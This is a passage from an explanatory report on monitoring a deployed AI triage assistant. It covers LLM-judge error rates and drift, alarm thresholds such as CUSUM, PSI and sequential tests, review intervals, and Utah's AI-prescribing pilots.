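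Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the same number of human grades alone only when the true error rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human grading alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

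The correction can also give impossible results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and estimated its specificity at 0.968 (a false positive rate of 3.2%) from 94 human-labelled pairs. Whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected share was negative, and the researchers reported zero. But the 3.2% is based on three mistakes, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

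This makes a judge a poor way to count the triage assistant's misses. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 would pick out about 40 of the 1,810 unflagged messages a day, of which 4 would be urgent. If the assistant's misses doubled, the judge's total would rise only to 44, but if the judge's specificity fell to 0.97, the total would rise to 58. The same judge would work very well for choosing which messages to read, because one in ten of its picks would be a missed patient, compared with one in 362 messages chosen at random. Real judges may be much less accurate, as the tools tested on Medicaid patients' messages were.

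### What judges miss

An automated check can agree closely with human graders and still miss serious errors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders in multi-turn conversations. Human reviewers read the full transcripts of test conversations. In one batch they found 9 recurring problems, of which the automated check had caught 2. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none.

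The judge had recorded many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its grading form had only three categories (the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and shopping carts under tone of voice. The check that could block a release used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not these grades. The zero is therefore evidence of bad design more than of a judge that couldn't detect errors. It also shows a limit of the correction, because a flagged share of zero gives no information about the true error rate. A hospital should plant some known errors and confirm that they reach the final count.

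### When the judge changes

LLM judges drift for the same reasons as the systems they grade. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. An average would hide that failure, and recalibration can't fix it because the scores no longer distinguish most of the proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known cases before using it. If the scores have bunched together, the team should not use the judge. If the ranking has changed, the team should rescore the old cases. If every score has moved by a similar amount, it can recalibrate.

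A judge's error rates also depend on what it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the figure was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Correcting one model's scores with the judge's error rates on another model could reverse which of the two appeared better. If the vendor replaces the model behind the triage assistant, the hospital should measure the judge's error rates again, even if the judge is the same.

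*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a way to tell whether the system or the judge has changed. At regular intervals, the current judge regrades a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded. Changes in the live system cannot affect these old outputs, so a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. With a stricter grading prompt, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

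Like a sentinel set, the fixed set does not reflect changes in the cases, and *PromptOps* (2026) points out that such changes can make an unchanged judge stop agreeing with people. Fresh human grades address this problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that people check every week on about 300 explanations. The sample includes explanations that the judge approved, sent for revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. Several people grade each explanation, and the judge must score no worse than two standard deviations below the average human grader. That standard allows for honest disagreement among graders, but it is easier to meet when they disagree more.

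### Combining judge and human grades

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human grades with a large number of judge grades. People grade a random sample of current outputs, and the judge grades both that sample and everything else. In the version that Fiedler describes, the estimate is

p = h + λ × (q_all − q_sample)

Here h is the share of the sample that people found wrong, q_all is the share of all outputs that the judge flags, and q_sample is the share of the sample that it flags. The weight λ sets how much the judge's flags affect the estimate.

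Suppose people grade 500 outputs and find 8 wrong (1.6%). The judge flags 3.4% of the same sample but only 3.0% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample contains a higher share of bad outputs than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.6 + (3.0 − 3.4) = 1.2%. For the judge in the earlier example, a λ of about a third gives the most precise estimate, 1.5%. Its variance is about a quarter lower than with human grades alone, which is equivalent to having people grade a third more outputs. With a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human grades.

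Prediction-powered inference does not need a stable judge, provided the human grades are a fresh random sample. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the true error rate has changed since people graded their sample, whereas the sensitivity-and-specificity correction stays accurate as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates. A team that can grade some outputs every week should therefore use prediction-powered inference, while a team with only old human grades has to use the correction and keep checking the judge's error rates.

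The savings in monitoring have been modest so far. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a small language model as it answered questions, with one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. Better judges shortened the delay further, to about step 450 with GPT-4.1. (The choice of alarm rule also affects these delays.)

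### The privacy cost of reading real conversations

Most of these methods require someone to read what patients wrote. At 50 messages a day, reviewers would read 1,400 in 28 days, some of which may describe an overdose or a miscarriage. Patients expect the hospital's clinicians to read their messages, but they may not expect the hospital to send those messages to another company's model for grading. Running the judge on the hospital's own machines would avoid that disclosure. For the sentinel set, which the hospital keeps for years, clinicians could rewrite real messages to remove details of the patient's life while keeping the symptoms and phrasing.

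Removing names from the sampled text is not enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify a user, and that automated detectors miss much of the sensitive information in chatbot conversations. Sidhu and colleagues raise similar concerns about pseudonyms and aggregated data. The hospital can limit the harm by sampling no more than it needs, restricting access to the sample, and deleting the text after a fixed period while keeping the labels and counts.

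Another option is to look only at patterns across many conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does. Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A similar tool could help the hospital detect input shift without anyone reading individual messages. For example, it could show that questions about a particular drug had doubled, or that a new clinic's patients were asking about different problems.

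An aggregate summary cannot show the catch rate, because that depends on whether the tool labelled each message correctly. A summary could also hide five misses among 2,000 messages by grouping them into a larger topic. Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot establish what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and that chat data do not directly show a system's full effects on society. If Clio-style summaries showed a rise in messages about rashes, a clinician would still have to read some of those messages to find out whether the tool was failing to flag urgent ones.

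## Setting the thresholds that raise an alarm

Each week, the hospital's reviewers find a few urgent messages that the triage assistant failed to flag. Two misses a week is normal and twenty would be an emergency, but the plan also has to specify what happens at four, five or six. The alarm threshold is the value at which a metric triggers an alarm. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, while a higher one lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a problem and the alarm.

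### Tolerable harm and statistical surprise

A threshold can be based on a judgement about harm or on statistics. The hospital's minimum catch rate of 92% is based on harm, and allows 8 missed urgent messages a day. A statistical threshold raises an alarm when a result would be very unlikely if the system still performed as it did at release.

A harm limit on its own can raise false alarms when data are scarce. Suppose clinicians now review 100 unflagged messages a day, or 700 a week, and find 4 misses one week. That suggests about 10 misses a day and a catch rate of 90%, which is below the limit. But even if the tool still caught 95%, reviewers would find 4 or more misses in 13% of weeks, so the hospital would have a false alarm about every eight weeks. Applying the limit to 12 weeks of reviews at a time would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3% per 12-week period, but the hospital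 would wait longer for each result.

With enough data, a statistical limit on its own can trigger an alarm over changes that don't matter. If clinicians had checked 100,000 urgent messages, a fall in the share detected from 95% to 94.7% would be more than four standard deviations below the baseline, but it would add only about one missed message every three days.

An unusual result can deserve attention even when it does little harm. At release, the triage assistant refuses or garbles 0.1% of messages, or 2 a day. Ten in a day might be tolerable, but at the baseline rate that would happen about once in 21,000 days, so the vendor has probably changed something. A plan therefore needs statistical limits to give early warning, as well as limits based on harm to protect patients.

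### Weekly counts and control charts

A control chart plots a metric over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside limits set from the baseline. The customary upper limit is

Upper limit = μ₀ + 3σ

where μ₀ is the baseline average and σ is the standard deviation of a single point. At release, 5 of the 1,810 unflagged messages a day are urgent, so 700 reviewed messages contain about 1.9 misses on average. The standard deviation of a rare count is roughly the square root of its average, here 1.4, which puts the limit at 6.1 and the first alarm at seven misses.

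The three-sigma rule assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which small counts don't have. It is safer to calculate the chance of reaching a count c from the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events:

P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^x / x!, summed from x = 0 to c − 1

Here λ is the expected number of misses per week. With λ = 1.93, six or more misses occur in 1.4% of weeks, or about once in 70 weeks. The hospital might accept that rate and set the alarm at six.

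If the tool's catch rate then falls to 90%, the expected count rises to 3.9. The alarm goes off in 19% of weeks, so detection takes about five weeks on average (1/0.193). The tool misses 5 extra urgent messages a day, or about 180 before the alarm goes off. In 12% of cases, ten weeks would pass without an alarm.

Reviewing more messages shortens the delay in detection. With 1,400 messages reviewed a week and an alarm at nine or more, false alarms would occur in 1.8% of weeks and detection would take 2.7 weeks. However, a clinician would need more than three hours a day to read the 200 daily messages.

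A weekly count works much better for a sudden collapse. If the catch rate dropped to 70%, the expected count would be 11.4 and the alarm would have a 97% chance of going off in the first week. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that, for tests of this family, the expected delay generally shrinks as the harm grows.

### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

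A weekly count ignores the weeks before it, so three counts of five in a row raise no alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is the number of misses found in week t, k is an allowance subtracted every week, and h is the alarm threshold. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good weeks can't offset later bad ones.

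The allowance should lie between the normal average and the average the hospital wants to detect. For Poisson counts the best value is (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀), which for 1.9 and 3.9 gives 2.8. Rounding up to k = 3 and setting h = 3 makes the sum easy to do by hand. If reviewers find 4, 5, 3 and 5 misses in successive weeks, S goes from 1 to 3, stays at 3, and reaches 5. The alarm goes off in the fourth week, although no single week reached six misses.

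The table compares the rules on the same 700 messages a week, for a sudden fall from 95% to 90%. The CUSUM figures assume S is zero when the fall begins.

| Rule | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect the fall | Extra urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more misses in a week | 21 | 2.9 | 102 |
| Six or more | 70 | 5.2 | 181 |
| Seven or more | 264 | 10.4 | 363 |
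| CUSUM, k = 3, h = 2 | 44 | 3.6 | 125 |
| CUSUM, k = 3, h = 3 | 104 | 4.7 | 163 |

The CUSUM with h = 3 results in fewer false alarms and about 18 fewer missed patients than the six-miss rule. The gain is modest because both rules depend on the same two to four misses a week.

JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide from a statistics software company, recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. The guide also describes a "head start", useful after a repair, in which S begins above zero. It cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier showing that this has little effect while the process is behaving normally. If the hospital restarted its CUSUM at 2 after an update, it would take 3.2 weeks instead of 4.7 to detect a tool that was still catching only 90%. The average time to a false alarm would fall only from 104 weeks to 97.

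A larger allowance, k, filters out changes too small to matter. The choice of k can therefore reflect a judgement about how large a change would be harmful, while h sets how much statistical evidence is needed to raise an alarm. SigmaXL, another software company, cites advice from Woodall and Faltin to raise k in order to filter out these small changes.

Experiments show the same trade-off in h. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, ran a CUSUM 48 times across 16 diseases, with an artificial shift in each run. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and detections from 41 to 38. The average delay for detected shifts rose from 1.46 to 2.87 windows of 1,200 cases. Adding up evidence also helps on a much shorter timescale. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM detected the start of invented material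 in a language model's answer 4.5 tokens sooner than a threshold on each token's score, with false alarms held equal.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants resemble those on whom a model was built. The analyst sorts cases into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

where q_j is the share of cases in category j at baseline and p_j is the current share. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no action, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher suggests rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis, who offered them without linking them to any particular size of shift or to sampling error.

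A fixed PSI cut-off ignores n, the number of current cases. If nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of categories, so chance produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n. With ten categories, that is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.0045 for 2,000. So the same cut-off is far too strict for a small clinic and very loose for the whole hospital group.

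Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each setting, with ten equally common categories:

| Cases in the sample | PSI of 0.25 or more, no real shift | PSI of 0.25 or more, true PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.03% |

The bottom right figure is weaker evidence against the customary thresholds than it seems, because a true PSI of 0.1 is only on the border of "investigate" and a large sample should rarely give a PSI above 0.25. The stronger criticism is that the border is arbitrary. In an earlier example, medication messages rose from 10% to 20% of the triage assistant's traffic, and that change alone raised its error rate by one percentage point. With two categories, the PSI is 0.1 × ln(2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.08, which counts as no change under the customary thresholds. If the mix had not changed,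 chance would push the PSI for a day's 2,000 messages above 0.002 only 5% of the time.

Correcting for sample size brings back the problem of harmless changes, because in a very large sample even a tiny shift is statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank state the largest shift it can tolerate in any category, such as five percentage points, and then calculate how large the statistic must be, at that sample size, to show that the shift exceeds this limit. A hospital could do the same for the share of messages from each clinic.

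### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If the hospital tests fresh data at the 5% level every week, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The six-miss rule, with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm each week, still has a 53% chance of at least one over the year. Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far also raises the chance of a false alarm, but more slowly, because successive tests share much of the same data.

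Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that people can check as often as they like. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a tolerated rise in the error rate, ε, and an acceptable probability, δ, of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From labelled cases at release, calculate an upper bound U on the original error rate.
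3. As new labelled cases arrive, keep recalculating a lower bound L_t on the current error rate. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, which is built to hold at every moment simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

This rule combines both kinds of threshold, because the tolerance ε is a harm limit and the two bounds account for chance. It raises an alarm only on strong evidence. In one simulation, the tolerance was 5 percentage points, and U, the upper bound on the error rate at release, was about 2.5 points above the rate measured on 1,000 labelled cases. The lower bound on the current error rate therefore had to rise about 7.5 points above that measured rate to raise an alarm.

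In return, the test doesn't raise an alarm over changes that look serious but do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Only shifting the digits' position consistently set off the alarm, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

The choice of bound matters when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound, has a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). For 700 messages and δ = 5%, that is 4.6 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a miss rate of about 0.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas get much tighter results from bounds that adapt to how much the errors vary.

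When performance may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late drop in performance. If the triage assistant missed 5 messages a day for 50 weeks and then 10 a day, the running average would take another 75 weeks to pass 8. As a remedy, they describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees an average of at least 1/δ time points before one. With weekly checks and a δ of 1%, that is at least 100 weeks.

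Scarce labels still delay the alarm. Zhang and colleagues extended this method to use a second model's labels as well as true ones. In their image test, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with true labels alone and 760 with both kinds. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart | Sudden, large changes | Uses only the latest result |
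| CUSUM | Small lasting changes and gradual decline | Needs k and h tuned to the baseline |
| Population stability index | Sudden or gradual changes in inputs, measured against a fixed baseline | Customary cut-offs ignore sample size |
| Sequential test | Lasting harm, when people check often | Slow with few labels, and a running average dilutes a late fall |

### How drift detectors compare

Software libraries offer dozens of drift detectors, but none is clearly best in recent comparisons. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors on 16 datasets with default settings. Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift. ADWIN, which compares older and newer data within an adjustable window, detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, and DDM, which watches for a rising error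 rate, raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the model it monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms when monitoring a naive Bayes classifier and 1,408 when monitoring a decision tree. Iovine and colleagues conclude that published rankings of detectors can change substantially with the method of evaluation. So a hospital can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold for its own tool.

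*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes added. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best overall, and settings tuned on other datasets beat the defaults. Shuffling each dataset beforehand to remove existing drift also removed seasonal and weekly cycles, which are likely to cause many false alarms in a live hospital.

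Comparisons are fairer when every detector has the same false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune each one to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. None of the settings tried for DDM achieved this, and Page-Hinkley needed a threshold so high that it missed every change in one of the test streams. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every concept shift. A test designed for repeated checks raised no false alarms, but its detection delay was 20% longer. The paper's own monitor performed best, but each stream was run only ten times, so the failures of the standard detectors are more informative than the ranking.

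In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring input data, using census records in which nothing changed. A PSI limit of 0.2 raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 12.2 days with 150, and on 1.6 days with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised them on an average of less than half a day at every sample size. With 200 records a day, Singh then gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest change after 2.0 days and PSI after 2.6. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, had a low false-alarm rate but never detected that change with its default settings.

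### Many metrics and alarm fatigue

The hospital's nine metrics easily become 40 once it splits them by clinic, language and age group. If each of the 40 has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The hospital would average 146 false alarms a year (40 × 0.01 × 365).

After investigating many false alarms, people begin to ignore alarms or switch them off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as AI systems grow, it may become harder to balance sensitivity against the burden on the staff who check each alert. If the triage assistant has one serious fall every two years, the 40 daily checks produce about 290 false alarms for each such fall. The weekly six-miss rule produces 1.5, so 40% of its alarms would be real.

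The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each of 40 checks may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.025%. This would raise the threshold for the weekly count of misses from six to nine. Detecting a fall to 90% would then take 57 weeks, and the tool would miss about 2,000 extra urgent messages.

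Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it. Without a correction, testing fourteen features separately at 5% should produce an alarm on about half of all days if the features are independent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reported as uncorrected had therefore probably been corrected already, so the results can't show how much the correction helps.

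It is better to allow more false alarms for the most important metrics and fewer for the rest. The hospital could keep the sensitive rule for missed urgent messages but require a much larger change before raising an alarm about, say, message length by clinic. It could also put less important metrics in a weekly report that triggers no alarms.

Staff should also receive related alarms as a single event. For example, a flu wave changes message topics, flag counts and waiting times together, but needs only one investigation. Iovine and colleagues count repeated alarms within a set window after a detected change as part of the same event, and Cerqueira and colleagues use a similar measure. The window should be short, and each alarm should stay visible inside the group, because a second fault can begin while people are investigating the first. Anthropic's three server faults in 2025 overlapped,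 and their mixed symptoms delayed the diagnosis.

### Baselines that update themselves

Some monitoring tools recalculate what is normal from recent data. This reduces false alarms when traffic is seasonal, but it can hide a slow decline even more than replacing the baseline every quarter does. Suppose the triage assistant's catch rate slips from 95% to 90% over a year, a tenth of a point each week. The expected number of misses in the weekly sample rises from 1.9 to 3.9, but it is never more than 0.1 above the average of the previous four weeks. By the end of the year, the six-miss rule, which uses the fixed baseline, would go off in 19% of weeks. A rule with a similar false-alarm rate that reset its threshold from the latest four weeks would go off in fewer than 2%.

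Thresholds can drift in the same way. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of AI agents, proposes a CUSUM whose threshold adjusts automatically to keep the long-run alarm rate at a chosen level. Its guarantee on false alarms applies while nothing has changed. If a tool is slowly getting worse, though, the threshold may rise along with the errors to keep the alarm rate constant.

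The problem also affects some statistically rigorous tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that new data differ from earlier data. After a shift, that evidence can start to shrink as the changed data become the norm. In their simulations, the method also behaved similarly during slow drift whether the drift was harmless or harmful, and it consistently detected only sharp changes.

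A moving baseline is still useful for finding sudden changes in inputs, such as a clinic's messages disappearing overnight, but the hospital should keep the fixed baseline for the catch rate. If an approved update calls for a new baseline, a named person should sign off on the new baseline, and the 92% minimum should stay the same.

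## How often to review, and what to re-check after a change

The interval between reviews limits how long a fault can run before anyone looks for it. In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues leave open how often to review and whether dates or events should determine the timing. The hospital can still work out an interval for the triage assistant if it first decides how much harm it would tolerate from a single fault.

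### Working out an interval from tolerable harm

The extra harm from a fault is roughly

H = Δe × V × T

Here Δe is the added error rate, V is the number of cases per day it applies to, and T is the number of days from the start of the fault until someone acts. T includes the wait for the next review, any further reviews needed before the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm, and the time it takes to respond.

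If the triage assistant's catch rate falls from 95% to 90% (Δe = 0.05) and it receives 100 urgent messages a day (V = 100), it misses 5 extra urgent messages a day. If the hospital will accept at most 50 extra misses from one fault, the fault has to be fixed within 10 days. A fix that takes 2 days leaves 8 days for detection, so a weekly review looks frequent enough.

In practice it is too slow, because the six-miss rule takes about five weeks on average to detect a fall of this size. Meeting every day instead of every week would help little, because clinicians would still read 100 messages a day. They would have to read more to detect the fall sooner. The table shows what the hospital would gain by quadrupling the sample, with the alarm set to keep the false-alarm rate about the same.

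| | 700 messages a week | 2,800 messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per day, at a minute each | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| Misses expected per week at 95% | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| Misses expected per week at 90% | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| Misses that raise an alarm | 6 | 15 |
| Average weeks between false alarms | 70 | 76 |
| Average weeks to detect the fall | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Extra urgent messages missed before the alarm | 181 | 61 |

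Five more hours of clinicians' time a day would prevent about 120 missed messages each time the tool's performance declined this much, but the hospital would still miss more than its limit of 50. Sampling doubtful messages more heavily could bring the number closer to that limit.

Larger faults need much more frequent checks. If the tool began labelling every message as routine, it would miss another 95 urgent messages a day and pass the limit of 50 in under 13 hours. No committee can meet that often, but software can easily detect a fault this large.

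The formula doesn't settle NIST's question, because hospitals still have to choose how large a fault to plan for and how many missed patients to accept, and careful hospitals could choose differently. But a hospital that writes down its choices can defend its review interval, and critics can see which number to dispute.

### Automatic checks, human review and review of the plan

A monitoring plan needs more than one review interval, because a single interval would be too slow for some faults and needlessly frequent for others. Software can check the system continually, but people need longer to judge whether its answers were right, and the plan itself changes even more slowly.

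| Activity | Interval for the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Software counts messages without a label | Every hour |
| Software checks that the tool is still flagging messages | After every 200 messages |
| Software runs the sentinel set | Every night |
| Clinicians count missed urgent messages in the sample | Every week |
| Staff review false flags and overruled flags | Every 28 days |
| Staff review catch rates for each group of patients | Every 90 days |
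| The hospital reviews the plan | Six months after launch, then every year |

At release the tool flags 9.5% of messages, so the chance of 200 in a row without a flag is about two in a billion. An alarm triggered by such a run would almost never be false as long as the mix of messages stayed the same. At 2,000 messages a day, it would go off about 2.4 hours after the tool stopped flagging. By then, about 10 more patients than usual would be waiting in the wrong queue.

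How often people review a measure depends on how quickly evidence builds up and how much harm a delay does. A monthly review is acceptable for false flags because they waste staff time but don't hide urgent patients. Reviewers wait 90 days to check catch rates for small groups, such as relatives, because a weekly figure would mostly reflect chance.

When the hospital reviews the plan, it checks whether the list of harms is still complete, whether the metrics and thresholds still fit, and whether the named owners still work there. Six months is long enough to get two sets of results for each group. The yearly interval after that is a judgement, because the formula can't supply it. Rao and colleagues also note the question of when re-evaluation should stop, for example once more powerful models are available. The hospital should keep checking as long as patients' messages pass through the tool.

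### Calendar reviews and event-driven reviews

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, and an event-driven review follows a specific change. Suppose an engineer edits the system prompt the day after a weekly review, and the catch rate drops to 70%. The tool would miss 25 extra urgent messages a day, or 150 in the six days before the next review. If the edit triggered a run of the sentinel set, the engineer would see, before the new prompt reached any patient, that it caught only about 140 of the set's 200 urgent messages, down from about 190.

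Event-driven reviews miss changes that nobody reports. Vendors sometimes change a model without announcing it, and patients' messages can shift too gradually to trigger a review. The hospital therefore needs scheduled reviews as well, and an event-driven review shouldn't postpone the next scheduled one. Otherwise a team that makes small changes every few weeks could put off the full review indefinitely.

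The plan should list the events that force a review and what to check first after each.

| Event | What to re-check first |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every sentinel message, the output format, and the error rates of any model judge |
| Edited system prompt | Every sentinel message, with refusals counted separately |
| New tool or data source | Messages that depend on it, and any permissions that come with it |
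| New user group | Catch rate in a labelled sample of that group's messages |
| New site | The whole baseline, measured again at that site |
| New law or clinical guidance | The definition of "urgent", the sentinel answers, and how long the logs hold patient data |
| Newly discovered attack | Test messages that use the attack, and old logs for signs of it |

Each event needs someone whose job is to notice it. An engineer will know about a prompt edit, but a new clinic may first appear in a contract that no engineer reads. The hospital can add a question to its purchasing and change-request forms about whether the request affects the triage assistant.

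Utah has written one of these events, a change in the law, into its agreements with companies that test medical AI. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules for a limited period. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health allows the office to require an amendment if there is a relevant change in the law during the pilot. If the parties can't agree on one, the agreement ends.

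### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

Nolla's pilot shows how a reviewer might reduce oversight as evidence accumulates. Its system issues first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

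In outline, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, so its version is probably closer to the protocol.

| Stage | ABC News, quoting the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
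|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | One physician approves each prescription |
| Second stage, up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician carries out daily reviews afterwards |
| Third stage | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Physicians review a sample each week |

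A simple calculation known as the rule of three shows how much a run of good results can establish. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

With no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence; with none in 500, it could be about 0.6%. Those limits may be acceptable when the error is a mildly unsuitable acne cream, but 0.6% would be far too high for a fatal error.

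According to the company, each step forward in the pilot requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement condition, but would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 11%. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, so the system could do slightly worse and still advance. Some disagreement is harmless, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams.

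The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because physicians can reject a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it. The number of prescriptions they rejected, and their reasons, would be better evidence of how the system will perform alone.

A large total can also include too few cases of a particular kind. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Its agreement originally let the system advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medications must now reach 250 separately. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had only 25. Having no errors in 25 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 11%, compared with 1.2% for 250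 cases.

The 0.6% bound no longer applies once the system changes. If Nolla replaced its model after 500 clean cases, the bound would apply only to the old model. It also would not cover teenagers or tablet prescriptions if Nolla added them, because none of the 500 cases would have included either. Nolla could recover some of the evidence by running the 500 stored cases through the new model and having physicians review only those where its prescription differed from the one they had already accepted. This would test the new model on patients like the earlier ones, but not on new kinds of patients.

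### Loosening oversight and tightening it again

There is a good case for loosening oversight. Patients wait longer when a physician has to approve each prescription, and a physician who has approved hundreds of correct ones may stop reading carefully. Physicians may do more good by spending that time on escalated cases and side effects. Nolla's treatments are low-risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

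Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the board sent a letter strongly recommending that Doctronic's pilot be suspended. Eleven of the 14 board members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The early results support neither suspension nor rapid expansion. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The company had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

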